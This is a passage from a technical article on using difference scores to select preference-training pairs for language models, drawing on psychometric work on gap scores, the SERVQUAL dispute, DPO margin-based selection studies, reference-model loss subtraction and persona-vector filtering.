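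## Choosing between subtraction and other ways of combining the two estimates

Subtraction gives the target a weight of 1 and the current estimate a weight of −1. Unless a theory fixes those weights, they are an assumption that a developer should test, because another combination of the two estimates may work better.

Published rules for selecting preference pairs differ in the sign of the weight they give the implicit margin. Huang and colleagues give it a negative weight and the explicit margin a positive one. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank pairs by the implicit margin alone, smallest first, so the explicit margin has a weight of zero. Deng and colleagues' BeeS method favors pairs on which both margins are large.

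Each rule did well in its inventors' own experiments. Training on 10 percent of the data, chosen by Qi and colleagues' rule, beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5 percent of cases. But their rule ranks pairs by the signed margin, so it selects the pairs with the most negative margins first. Deng and colleagues found that such pairs were far worse for training than random ones. The table shows the win rates of models trained on 2,000 pairs from different parts of the implicit margin's range.

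| Implicit margin of the selected pairs | Summarization (TL;DR) | Helpful and harmless dialogue (HH) | General chat (UltraFeedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Nearest zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Random pairs | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |

Deng and colleagues found that larger implicit margins were better on two datasets, but on summarization, margins near zero beat both extremes. Neither a positive nor a negative weight can reproduce that pattern. These results conflict with those of Qi and colleagues, possibly because the margins came from different kinds of models. Qi and colleagues used models that had finished preference training, while Deng and colleagues used a small model trained on 2,000 pairs. A weight that suits one dataset or source of margins may not suit another.

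### Testing the weights with a regression

Edwards treats a difference score as a hypothesis about how two measurements relate to some outcome. To test it, a researcher enters both measurements in a regression, along with their squares and their product. With T for the target and C for the current estimate, the equation is

outcome = b₀ + b₁T + b₂C + b₃T² + b₄TC + b₅C²

Plain subtraction fits if b₁ and b₂ are equal in size with opposite signs and b₃, b₄, and b₅ are zero. A squared gap, which expands to T² − 2TC + C², fits if b₁ and b₂ are zero, b₃ equals b₅, and b₄ is −2 times b₃.

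A developer could train copies of a model on 300 small batches of preference pairs, chosen to have different combinations of margins, and record how much each copy improves. Suppose the result is

improvement = 0.4T − 0.1C

A batch with average margins of 3 and 1 has the same gap score as a batch with average margins of 6 and 4, because subtraction discards the overall level of the margins. However, the regression predicts an improvement of 1.1 points from the first batch and 2.0 from the second.

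A gap can also correlate with an outcome because of only one of its parts. Researchers often found that job satisfaction correlated with the difference between what employees had expected and what they experienced, and took this as evidence that people are satisfied when a job meets their expectations. Edwards cites later regressions in which satisfaction depended on the experiences, regardless of expectations.

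A difference score with high reliability still needs this test. Edwards criticizes studies that used a difference score without further checks after finding that its reliability exceeded the conventional threshold of 0.70.

The squared terms matter when increasing a variable helps only up to a point. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt and compared ways of building preference pairs from them. Pairs worked best when the rejected response had a reward two standard deviations below the average. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this choice gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18 percent, about 3 points above the usual method of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Pairs with small margins also did poorly, so the benefit seems to rise with the explicit margin and then fall. A regression would represent this with a negative b₃.

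Absolute gaps such as M1 need a different equation, because their slope changes abruptly where the target and the current estimate are equal. Edwards and Parry (2018), in *On the Use of Spline Regression in the Study of Congruence*, estimate the point of change from the data instead of assuming it. In one of their examples, an employee's stress starts to rise only when the job's demands exceed the employee's abilities by some amount. Training might likewise bring little benefit until the gap passes a threshold.

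Sorting pairs into groups such as "behind," "on target" and "ahead" still relies on these assumptions, since the groups come from the same subtraction. It also loses information. Edwards reports that cutting a normally distributed difference into three equal groups lowers the variance it explains by about 26 percent, which reduces statistical power as much as discarding 28 percent of the sample.

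The regression needs a measured outcome, and it needs a large sample, especially to estimate the squared and product terms. If the two estimates correlate strongly, few units have large gaps, so the effect of a gap is hard to detect by any method.

Ordinary regression also assumes that its predictors contain no error. Suppose an outcome depends exactly on the true gap, with weights of 1 and −1. If the target and current estimates have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, standard deviations of 1, and a correlation of 0.3, the regression would give weights of about 0.53 and −0.76. These weights differ in size because the target is measured less precisely, so the difference is not evidence that the gap is the wrong concept. They are still the right weights for predicting the outcome from these noisy measurements.

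Huang and colleagues suggest that future work could automatically set β, their parameter for the ratio between the two margins, and regression is one candidate method. *Data-DPO* (2026) departs further from fixed subtraction. It trains a scoring function to predict which training examples suit a particular model, then selects examples by combining that score with a separate quality score and a measure of diversity.

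### The SERVQUAL dispute

Marketing offers the closest human precedent for an argument over gap scores. Customers who fill in SERVQUAL, a 1988 questionnaire, rate the service they expect from an excellent company and the service they perceive from a particular one, using the same 22 items. Service quality is the perceived rating minus the expected one. Expected service corresponds to the target and perceived service to the current model, so a SERVQUAL score is a gap score with its sign reversed.

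Tom Brown, Gilbert Churchill and Paul Peter published a critique of SERVQUAL in 1993. They preferred to have customers compare the service with their expectations directly, without subtraction. They also advised against difference scores in consumer research generally in *Caution in the Use of Difference Scores in Consumer Research* (1993). SERVQUAL's creators, Parasuraman, Berry and Zeithaml, addressed the objections one by one in *More on Improving Service Quality Measurement* (1993).

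The critics' own data supported SERVQUAL on reliability. Expectations had a reliability of 0.94 and perceptions 0.96, the two correlated at only 0.34, and their difference had a reliability of 0.94. (The short formula gives 0.92, but it assumes equal standard deviations, and expectations varied less than perceptions.) Parasuraman and colleagues, whose earlier work had found values from 0.87 to 0.92, argued that a low correlation was expected because a customer with high standards for department stores has no particular reason to rate one store highly.

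These coefficients measure how consistently customers answered related questions in one sitting. A customer in a bad mood that day would give consistently low ratings, and the mood would count as true variance. Reliability across prompts scored by a single reward model has the same limitation.

The critics also objected that difference scores have restricted variance. Most customers expect very good service, so expectations cluster near the top of the scale. If everyone expects a 7 on a seven-point scale, a customer who rates the service a 6 reports a shortfall of only 1, and the scores of good companies bunch together. In *Measuring service quality*, Fogarty, Catts and Forlin note the concern that such a ceiling could also lower reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted the point about variance but argued that it matters mainly when a researcher tries to explain the difference scores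 statistically. A manager can still use the scores to find the largest shortfall.

The third objection was that SERVQUAL scores correlate with the expectation and perception ratings they are computed from, as any difference score does. The critics saw this as a failure of discriminant validity, which requires that a measure not correlate highly with measures of unrelated things. Parasuraman and colleagues answered that service quality, as they define it, is related to expectations and perceptions. They are right about the definition, but their answer doesn't show that subtracting expectations adds anything useful.

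Their best argument for doing so was diagnosis. They gave an insurance company's average perceived scores and gaps on the five dimensions of service that SERVQUAL covers. Subtracting each gap from the perceived score gives the expected score:

| Dimension | Expected service | Perceived service | Perceived minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangibles (equipment, appearance) | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Reliability | 6.4 | 4.8 | −1.6 |
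| Responsiveness | 6.4 | 5.1 | −1.3 |
| Assurance | 6.4 | 5.4 | −1.0 |
| Empathy | 6.2 | 5.1 | −1.1 |

Customers got what they expected from tangibles, but assurance fell a full point short. A manager who saw only the perceived scores would still work on tangibles first. A developer who sets different targets for different kinds of request could make the same mistake by looking only at the current model's scores. If the target is the same for every kind of request, subtraction can't change the order of priorities.

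*Alternative Scales for Measuring Service Quality* (Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry, 1994) reports a larger study, with 3,069 responses to 12,470 questionnaires sent to customers of four companies. One version of the questionnaire asked for separate ratings of perceived, desired and minimum acceptable service. The others asked customers to compare the service with those standards directly. For the separate ratings, the usual internal-consistency coefficient put the reliability of the gap between perceived and desired service at 0.75 to 0.95 across dimensions and companies. A formula designed for difference scores gave mostly lower values, down to 0.65.

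Perceptions alone predicted customers' overall quality ratings better than the gap between perceived and desired service did. Perceptions explained 72 to 86 percent of the variance, depending on the company, while the gap explained 51 to 60 percent. The critics' data had shown a small advantage for the gap, which had a correlation of 0.79 with one measure of overall quality, compared with 0.77 for perceptions.

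Direct comparisons also predicted better than calculated gaps in most cases, but they had other problems. On average, customers who compared perceived and desired service directly rated service above the level they desired on nearly every dimension at every company. Customers who rated the two separately put perceived service below desired service, on average, everywhere except on one dimension at one company. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the direct ratings were probably inflated, because desired service is a kind of ideal. At the retail chain, 18.2 percent of customers who made two direct comparisons gave at least one logically impossible pair of answers, compared with 1.8 percent of those who gave separate ratings.

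Edwards argues that asking people to report a discrepancy directly only moves the subtraction from the researcher to the respondent. In data on 13 aspects of people's jobs, reported discrepancies behaved like a difference between actual and wanted amounts for only 5 aspects. The two amounts typically explained 28 percent of the variance in the reported discrepancy. A developer who asks a language model judge how far a response falls short of the ideal should therefore also have the judge score the response and the ideal separately, and check whether the direct answers follow from those scores.

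Information systems researchers continued the argument. *Cautions on the use of the SERVQUAL measure* analyzed answers from 138 customers and linked difference scores to problems of both reliability and validity. Pitt, Watson and Kavan (1997), in *Measuring Information Systems Service Quality*, considered the reliability problem much exaggerated. They conceded that perceptions alone might predict slightly better, but thought managers would lose too much diagnostic information without measures of expectations.

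The evidence mostly supports SERVQUAL's defenders on reliability and its critics on prediction. Comparing perceptions alone with the gap tests only two weights on expectations, 0 and −1, and the best weight could be some other value. *Difference Scores versus Direct Effects in Service Quality Measurement* (2002) notes that earlier consumer research had not tested whether perceptions and expectations have equal and opposite effects.

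### Estimating the true gap

Regression requires an outcome to predict, which a developer often doesn't have. If the aim is only to estimate each unit's true gap, the developer can find better weights from the reliabilities of the two estimates and the correlation between them.

The simplest correction shrinks every gap toward the average:

estimated true gap = average gap + reliability × (observed gap − average gap)

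With an average gap of 1 and a reliability of 0.5, an observed gap of 4 becomes 2.5, and an observed gap of 2 becomes 1.5. These estimates are more realistic, but their order stays the same because the same factor applies to every pair. Someone who only wants the top 40 percent of pairs will therefore select the same ones with or without the correction.

Shrinking toward separate group averages can change the order of the pairs. Cronbach and Furby recommend it when groups differ and the samples are large enough. Suppose pairs about medicine have an average gap of 3 and pairs about cooking have an average gap of 0, with a reliability of 0.5 in both groups. If a medical pair and a cooking pair both had an observed gap of 2, their estimated true gaps would be 2.5 and 1.

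Frederic Lord proposed a more flexible estimator, which gives the two measurements separate weights. It is the regression of the true gap on both observed estimates. True gaps are unobservable, but their covariances with the estimates follow from the reliabilities. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 1 and independent errors, the target's covariance with the true gap is r₁ − c, and the current estimate's is c − r₂. Solving the regression gives

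weight on target = [r₁ − c² − c(1 − r₂)] / (1 − c²)

weight on current estimate = −[r₂ − c² − c(1 − r₁)] / (1 − c²)

If the target has a reliability of 0.6, the current estimate has a reliability of 0.9, and the two correlate at 0.3, Lord's estimator gives the target a weight of about 0.53 and the current estimate a weight of about −0.76. These are the same weights as in the earlier regression example, where the outcome was equivalent to the true gap. The squared correlation with the true gap is 0.68 for Lord's estimator and 0.64 for plain subtraction.

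Two preference pairs show how the order can change. The numbers are in standard deviations from the average.

| Pair | Target | Current estimate | Plain gap | Lord's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.4 | 0.95 |

Pair A has the larger plain gap, but most of it comes from a high target score, which is the less reliable measurement. Pair B's gap comes mainly from a low current estimate, so more of it is likely to be real.

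The target can help correct the current estimate because the two are correlated. If two pairs have the same observed implicit margin and one has a larger explicit margin, that pair's true implicit margin is probably larger too. Cronbach and Furby extend the method to use other information, which for preference pairs might include response length or a second reward model's score. They also adapt it to linked errors, in which case the developer needs both the linked and the independent correlation.

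The gain over plain subtraction is often modest. In the example, multiplying each estimate by its own reliability, for weights of 0.6 and −0.9, also gives a squared correlation of 0.68. If the two estimates have equal reliabilities and equal standard deviations, Lord's weights are equal and opposite, so the scores fall in the same order as plain gaps. The advantage grows when one measurement is much worse than the other. With a target reliability of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.1, the squared correlation rises from 0.56 with plain subtraction to 0.72 with Lord's weights. But the weight on the target is then only 0.28, so the score mostly reflects the current estimate, and it may be better to improve the target measurement than to reweight it.

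Estimated true gaps are unsuitable for some other calculations. Maassen, a methodologist at Utrecht University, showed that when the usual test for an individual's change uses a reliability-weighted estimate of that change, the properties of the test's confidence interval are unclear. Cronbach and Furby also warn against correlating estimated gaps with other variables. Suppose prompt length, measured in standard deviations, has a covariance of 0.5 with the target and 0.2 with the current estimate from the main example. Its covariance with the true gap is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Dividing by the true gap's standard deviation, 0.95, gives the true correlation, 0.32. Plain gaps would correlate with length at 0.25, and Lord's estimates at only 0.14, even though Lord's estimates are more accurate for individual gaps. The developer should calculate this correlation from the covariances rather than from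 individual scores.

### Residual change

A residual change score is a unit's final score minus the score predicted from its initial value. This follows Lord's advice to hold the initial value constant, and these scores are uncorrelated with the observed initial scores. Many researchers therefore used them as a corrected version of the raw gain.

Cronbach and Furby reject this interpretation because the calculation usually removes some real change. Suppose training moves every test item exactly halfway from its initial score to 100. An item that starts at 20 rises to 60, and an item that starts at 80 rises to 90. The first gains 40 points and the second gains 10, but both have a residual of zero because the initial scores predict the final ones perfectly. A developer who read the residuals as corrected gains would conclude that the items had improved equally.

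Residuals show which units changed more or less than similar units. Cronbach and Furby advise basing the prediction on everything known about the starting point, not just one initial score.

The same method works for a gap between two margins. A developer can predict each pair's implicit margin from its explicit margin and look for pairs that fall below the prediction. Suppose the model has learned 30 percent of the target margin on average. A pair with a target of 3 and a current margin of 0.9 has a residual of zero, although it is still 2.1 points from its target. A pair with a target of 1 and a current margin of 0 is only 1 point from its target, but its residual is −0.3 because it is further behind than is usual for that target.

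### Latent difference models

Edwards suggests structural equation modeling as a remedy for measurement error in regressions. The researcher measures each quantity several times and fits a model in which the repeated measurements reflect an unobserved, or latent, true value. A latent difference model defines the gap as the difference between two such values. It estimates the gap's average, variance and relationships with other variables without first calculating a gap for each unit.

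For example, suppose two reward models score every pair, and the developer measures the implicit margin under two wordings not used for the reward models. If all the errors are independent, the covariance between the two explicit margins is the target's true variance, say 2.0, and the covariance between the two implicit margins is the current estimate's true variance, say 1.2. If explicit and implicit margins have a covariance of 0.8, the true gap has a variance of 2.0 + 1.2 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

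A latent model still counts a mistake shared by all the reward models as part of the true target. It also requires the two margins to be on the same scale. A developer who wants to rank individual pairs still has to estimate each pair's score, and therefore still has to choose weights.

### Which method to use

The right method depends on what the developer wants to know and what data are available.

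| Purpose | Data needed | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Measure distance from one fixed target | Current estimates | Subtraction |
| Find the largest shortfalls when targets differ | Both estimates, in the same units | Subtraction, with both estimates shown beside the gap |
| Predict an outcome | Both estimates, plus the outcome for a sample of units | Regression with free weights |
| Rank units by their true gaps | Both estimates, their reliabilities and their correlation | Lord's estimator, or subtraction if the reliabilities and spreads are similar |
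| Find units that lag behind similar ones | Both estimates | Residuals |
| Relate true gaps to another variable | Repeated measurements of both estimates, plus the other variable | Covariances or a latent difference model |

With preference data, the developer usually wants to predict which pairs will improve the model. If the developer can do enough training runs to measure that improvement, a regression is the best choice. Edwards advises confirming any unexpected pattern on new data, so the developer should fit the weights on some batches, test them on others, and compare them with plain subtraction and with each margin alone. If the fitted weights do no better on the new batches, subtraction is the simpler choice.

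When no outcome is available, a developer can run a small replication study to estimate the reliabilities that Lord's estimator needs. A developer with neither an outcome nor the reliabilities can still subtract if there is good reason to think that one point on the target estimate equals one point on the current estimate.

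## Selecting training data by the size of the gap

After choosing a score, a developer usually ranks the preference pairs by it and trains on those with the highest scores. These pairs score high partly because their true gaps are large and partly because their measurement errors happened to be positive, so regression toward the mean limits the gain from selection.

### How much random error costs

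If true gaps and errors are both normally distributed, we can calculate the loss from the standard deviation of the observed gaps, s, and their reliability, r. The top 10 percent of a normal distribution averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected pairs' observed gaps average about 1.75s above the mean. On average, only a fraction r of that difference is real and the rest is measurement error, so their true gaps average about 1.75rs above the mean.

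A developer who could see the true gaps would do better. True gaps have a standard deviation of s√r, so the best 10 percent of them average 1.75s√r above the mean. Dividing the actual gain by the possible gain gives

share of the possible gain = rs / (s√r) = √r

The 1.75 cancels, so the result is the same whatever fraction the developer keeps. A reliability of 0.5 yields 71 percent of what perfect selection would, and 0.3 yields 55 percent.

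Selection can therefore work well on average and still be wrong about many individual pairs. When reliability is 0.5, only about 47 percent of the pairs in the observed top tenth are also in the true top tenth. Most of the others have true gaps that are above average but not exceptional.

The formula assumes that every pair has the same error variance. Suppose true gaps have a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, but the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 90 percent of pairs and 2 for the other 10 percent, perhaps because they contain long technical answers. The noisier pairs would then make up about a quarter of the top 10 percent by measured gap.

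### Why wrong labels are worse

Random error leads the developer to pick some pairs with ordinary gaps, which teach the model less than hoped. A wrong label trains the model toward the worse response. Pairs with wrong labels also tend to rank at the top by signed gap, as the *Zulu Dawn* pair did.

The table shows how strong this effect could be if 5 percent of pairs are mislabelled, the gaps of correctly labelled pairs are normally distributed, and the gaps of mislabelled pairs have the same spread but a mean 3 standard deviations higher. It also shows a milder case, in which the mean is only 1 standard deviation higher. These assumptions are invented, not estimated from any dataset.

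| Pairs selected | Share mislabelled, mean 3 SD higher | Share mislabelled, mean 1 SD higher |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 77% | 23% |
| Top 10% | 46% | 18% |
| Top 40% | 12% | 9% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Being more selective makes the problem worse. More precise measurement would not help if every reward model made the same labelling mistakes. With a reliability of 0.5, removing all the random error would shrink the spread of the gaps and put the mislabelled pairs 4.2 standard deviations above the rest instead of 3. Their share of the top 10 percent would rise slightly, to about 50 percent.

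Discarding the examples with the largest gaps can reduce the share of wrong labels. Under the first set of assumptions, a developer who discarded the top 5 percent and kept the next 35 percent would have about 3 percent wrong labels instead of 12 percent. Taking absolute values, as alignment potential does, serves the same purpose.

### When the gap selects better than one estimate alone

A developer can also rank pairs by the target or the current estimate alone. The best score is the one that correlates most strongly with benefit, meaning how much training on a pair improves the model. If everything is normally distributed, the average benefit of the selected pairs is proportional to this correlation.

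Suppose the developer has rescaled both estimates to a standard deviation of 1 and they are uncorrelated. Let a be the correlation between benefit and the more predictive estimate, and b the correlation for the less predictive one, each taken in the direction the gap uses it (high target, low current estimate). The covariance of the gap with standardized benefit is a + b, and the gap's variance is 2, so

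correlation of the gap with benefit = (a + b)/√2

This exceeds a when a + b > a√2, which means

b > (√2 − 1)a ≈ 0.41a

The gap predicts benefit better than the stronger estimate only if the weaker estimate predicts it at least 0.41 times as well as the stronger one. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.20, the gap correlates with benefit at 0.35, higher than either estimate alone. With b = 0.05, the correlation is only 0.25, and the developer should rank by the stronger estimate. The best weights, proportional to a and b, would do at least as well in both cases, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.30.

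Noise alone rarely pushes an estimate below this threshold. If the true scores of both estimates predicted benefit equally well, the ratio of b to a would be the square root of the ratio of their reliabilities. It would fall to 0.41 only if one estimate were about one-sixth as reliable as the other. Estimates usually fail the test because they are only weakly related to benefit.

If the two estimates have a correlation c, the gap's variance is 2 − 2c and the threshold becomes √(2 − 2c) − 1. At c = 0.5 the threshold is zero, so any positive b is enough. A higher correlation makes the gap less reliable, but it also makes it easier for the gap to outperform either estimate alone, because subtraction removes shared variation that may be unrelated to benefit.

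### A repeatable ranking of unhelpful pairs

A developer could rank preference pairs very reliably and still pick the wrong ones. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how difficult such pairs are for a model to learn. They tracked 300 test pairs through 40 DPO training runs, ten for each of four models, with different training subsets and seeds. For each pair, they recorded the step after which the model's implicit margin stayed above a threshold. The models learned the pairs in a very consistent order.

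Checking a large dataset at every training step would be too expensive, so they used a cheaper measure, the validation loss. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half, and scored every pair with the model that had not seen it. They repeated this three times and averaged. The loss for one pair is

validation loss = log(1 + e^(−implicit margin))

An implicit margin of 3 gives a loss of 0.05, a margin of 0 gives 0.69, and a margin of −3 gives 3.05. The average validation loss correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with the average step at which each model learned a pair.

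Training on the pairs with the highest losses made the models worse. This happened with four models and two datasets, each over three seeds. The proposed remedy, Selective DPO, trains only on the easier pairs, which were half the data in the main comparison. On AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, Mistral-7B scored 27.1 percent with Selective DPO and 15.1 with ordinary DPO. Llama-3-8B scored 24.9 and 18.2. The ordinary DPO figures came from Meng and colleagues' experiments, so small differences in setup may account for part of the gain. However, the easier pairs still gave better results in the three-seed experiments, which used learning rates tuned for ordinary DPO.

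Wrong labels are one obvious explanation. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40 percent of pairs, and performance still dropped, so they concluded that label noise is not the main cause. The test rules out that most of those labels were wrong, but many still could have been. If 30 percent were wrong, flipping every label would leave 70 percent wrong. A more selective test supports their view better. When they flipped only the labels that conflicted with scores from the reward model ArmoRM, the length-corrected scores rose by just 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama.

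Examples from the far end of the ranking look mislabelled. Of the three pairs with the highest losses in one dataset, the researchers judged two to be mislabelled. In one of these, the task is to say whether a sentence follows from a text, and a gushing paragraph about the World Cup is labelled as better than the answer "Yes." Pairs around the 60th percentile, where performance starts to decline, had correct labels but required arithmetic or translation from Japanese into Filipino.

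Gao and colleagues think that such pairs exceed the model's capacity. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for a 14-billion-parameter one. Leaving out the hard pairs can also lower scores. Mistral scored 14.5 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after training on the easiest half, compared with 30.4 percent after ordinary DPO. With the easiest 60 percent, it scored 28.6 percent. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to missing mathematics examples and partly to answers in the wrong format.

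The square-root formula describes how much of the possible gain in the true score a developer obtains. For benefit, the relevant quantity is

correlation of observed score with benefit = √r × correlation of true score with benefit

If the last correlation is negative, a more reliable score selects worse data.

### Selecting small implicit margins

Qi and colleagues recommend almost the opposite of Selective DPO. They keep the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest implicit margins. The DPO loss falls as the implicit margin rises, so if the same model had scored the pairs, these would be the ones Gao and colleagues discard.

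The argument for choosing pairs with small margins is that they change the model more. DPO multiplies a pair's gradient, which determines the direction and size of the training step, by a weight of 1/(1 + e^(margin)). This weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but 0.05 at a margin of 3, so training barely uses a pair that the model already gets right. At a margin of −3 the weight is 0.95, so the pair moves the model a long way, which is harmful if the label is wrong. Qi and colleagues set this case aside by assuming that well-labelled data has no negative margins, although their ranking puts the most negative margins first.

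They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on subsets of four datasets. The table gives its length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Smallest margins (10%) | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Selecting for small margins beat random selection on all four, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. These gains are smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 2 points, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. The fact that all four results favor the method is some evidence for it, but weaker than Gao and colleagues' evidence that high-loss pairs do harm.

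Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the selected pairs. On SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, keeping 10 percent gave an accuracy of 70.6 percent on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, while keeping 5 percent gave 62.8 percent. Too little data may not explain the drop, because 5 percent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 10 percent of UltraFeedback, only about 6,000 pairs, gave 73.3 percent. The drop could also come from wrong labels, if they make up more of the most extreme 5 percent. Training on a random 5 percent of SHP would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include this test.

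Several differences between the studies could reconcile their results:

- **The model that computes the margins.** Gao and colleagues used copies of the model they were going to train, so a low margin meant that this model had trouble learning the pair. Qi and colleagues used a separate model that had already finished preference training. A small margin from that model might mean only that the two responses are close in quality.
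- **The amount of data.** The easiest 10 percent may be too easy. Gao and colleagues also found that keeping too few pairs hurts. In their three easiest examples, the rejected response is babyish role-play full of giggles and bounces, which a model learns to avoid quickly.
- **The comparison itself.** Qi and colleagues report beating a method they call SDPO and attribute to Gao and colleagues. They describe it as choosing large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas the original paper describes a ranking by validation loss. Their result may therefore not be a test of Selective DPO.

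Whether pairs with a small gap are useful also depends on the training objective. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the ratings of the two responses in each pair, and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each group. With DPO, performance fell as the ratings got closer. The same close pairs were useful when they trained the model only to imitate the preferred response. They suggest that DPO on two similar responses can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one.

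This doesn't resolve the conflict over DPO, because Qi and colleagues also used DPO. Pang and colleagues measured difficulty by ratings rather than implicit margins, and the two measures select different pairs. Gao and colleagues found that rating differences overlapped heavily between their easy, medium and difficult groups.

A direct test would be to compute margins for one dataset with both kinds of model, then train the same model on the top and bottom 10 and 50 percent of each ranking, using several seeds. Until someone runs this test, pairs with strongly negative implicit margins are the riskiest to select, because Deng and colleagues also found them much worse than randomly chosen pairs. A signed gap ranks many of these pairs near the top.

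### Subtracting a reference model's loss

Researchers used gaps to choose training data before preference training became common. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, subtracted one model's loss from another's. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct answer, so lower is better and the sign of the gap reverses:

reducible holdout loss = current model's loss − reference model's loss

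The reference model learns from a separate holdout set, so its loss estimates how well a model could predict an example without having trained on it. An example that the current model has already learned has a low loss and therefore a small gap. A mislabelled example has a high loss under both models, and subtraction removes most of it. The gap is large only when the current model does badly on an example the reference model can predict.

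The formula comes from asking which example would most improve the current model's predictions on the holdout set. Answering this directly would mean training on every candidate. By Bayes' rule, an example helps predict the holdout set as much as the holdout set helps predict the example, so the second quantity can be calculated instead. The exact calculation requires a reference model trained on both the holdout set and everything the current model has seen. Mindermann and colleagues replaced that reference model with a small model trained once, on the holdout set alone.

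These shortcuts changed the ranking considerably. The rank correlation with the most faithful version they could run was 0.75 after they replaced a group of five networks with one, 0.63 when they stopped updating the reference model, and 0.51 when they also made that model smaller. Part of this divergence arose because models trained on different selections become less alike. The simplified version still worked well in their experiments.

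At each step, they drew a large random batch and trained on the 10 percent of examples with the largest gaps. The table gives final test accuracy in percent. Clothing-1M contains about a million clothing photos from the web, many of them mislabeled. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard image datasets, and CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical.

| Dataset | Random | Highest current loss | Lowest reference loss | Largest difference |
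|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 70 | 65 | 48 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 90 | 60 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% label noise | 85 | 28 | 62 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54 | 42 | 43 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% label noise | 50 | 4 | 43 | 60 |
| CoLA | 76 | 78 | 69 | 80 |

Selecting by the difference beat selecting by either part alone in every row. Selecting by current loss alone collapsed when the researchers corrupted 10 percent of the labels, because it picked far more corrupted examples than random selection did. On Clothing-1M, selecting by the difference matched random selection's best accuracy in 18 times fewer steps, averaged over several network designs.

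On three datasets, with or without added noise, each part alone did worse than random, but their difference did better. The 0.41 rule cannot explain this, because two scores that both correlate negatively with benefit cannot produce a difference that correlates positively. One likely reason is that the rule assumes a linear relationship. High loss may indicate greater benefit for most examples but not at the extreme, where wrong labels are common, and only the extreme matters when a developer keeps 10 percent of the examples.

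Later results are more mixed. *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025) used the same method as a baseline for image classification. It reports that the method reached reasonably good accuracy within a few epochs (passes through the data) but then improved little, and ended with lower accuracy than the other leading methods.

Fan and Jaggi (2023) adapted the idea to text in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a small model and scored each passage by the model's loss early in training minus its loss late in training, then gave a larger model the highest-scoring passages first. In five of six settings, the larger model predicted new text better than it did with random ordering, but the best setting lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by only about 1.6 percent. The scores were not comparable between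 kinds of text, and when all the text was ranked together instead of within each source, predictions improved for four sources and got worse for three, including code. A developer ranking preference pairs from several topics should check for the same problem, and may need to select within each topic.

The subtraction is still in use. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) lists several successors, including Rho-1, which selects individual tokens; JEST and ACID, which select whole batches of image and text data; and BLADE, which keeps updating the reference model during training. *Replay on Demand* (2026) combines the current model's loss with stored losses from two fixed reference models to balance learning new material against forgetting old.

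A substitute that takes less compute seems safer for the reference model than for the current one. *Data-DPO* reports that examples selected using a version of the model already trained on 5 percent of the data were less useful than those selected using the original model. Gao and colleagues similarly found that a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with its own difficulty ranking than with one from a 3-billion-parameter model.

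### Subtracting the model's own response

Developers can also use a gap to find training data that would give a model an unwanted trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced one such score, the projection difference, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. Projecting a response's activations onto this direction gives a number for how strongly the response expresses the trait. The score is

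projection difference = projection of the training response − projection of the model's own response to the same prompt

The difference between the two scores is meant to predict what training will change. Suppose a prompt asks for a villain's speech, and the training response scores 5 for evil while the model's own response scores 4.8. The difference is only 0.2, so training on that response should change little. Another prompt asks for medical advice, and the training response scores 2 while the model's own scores −1, a difference of 3. Ranking by the training responses' scores alone would put the speech first, while ranking by the difference would put the medical advice first.

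In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared the projection difference with a "vector filter", which uses the projection of the training response alone. They took four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. Both methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. On mathematics solutions containing mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. The projection difference did better there, but was less reliable than slower methods that estimate each example's effect on the model's weights.

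The result reversed on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training a base model on all the English data raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, from 38 to 67. It also raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. The vector filter gave the best results overall. Training on only the 5 percent of examples it ranked safest also gave an MT-Bench score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

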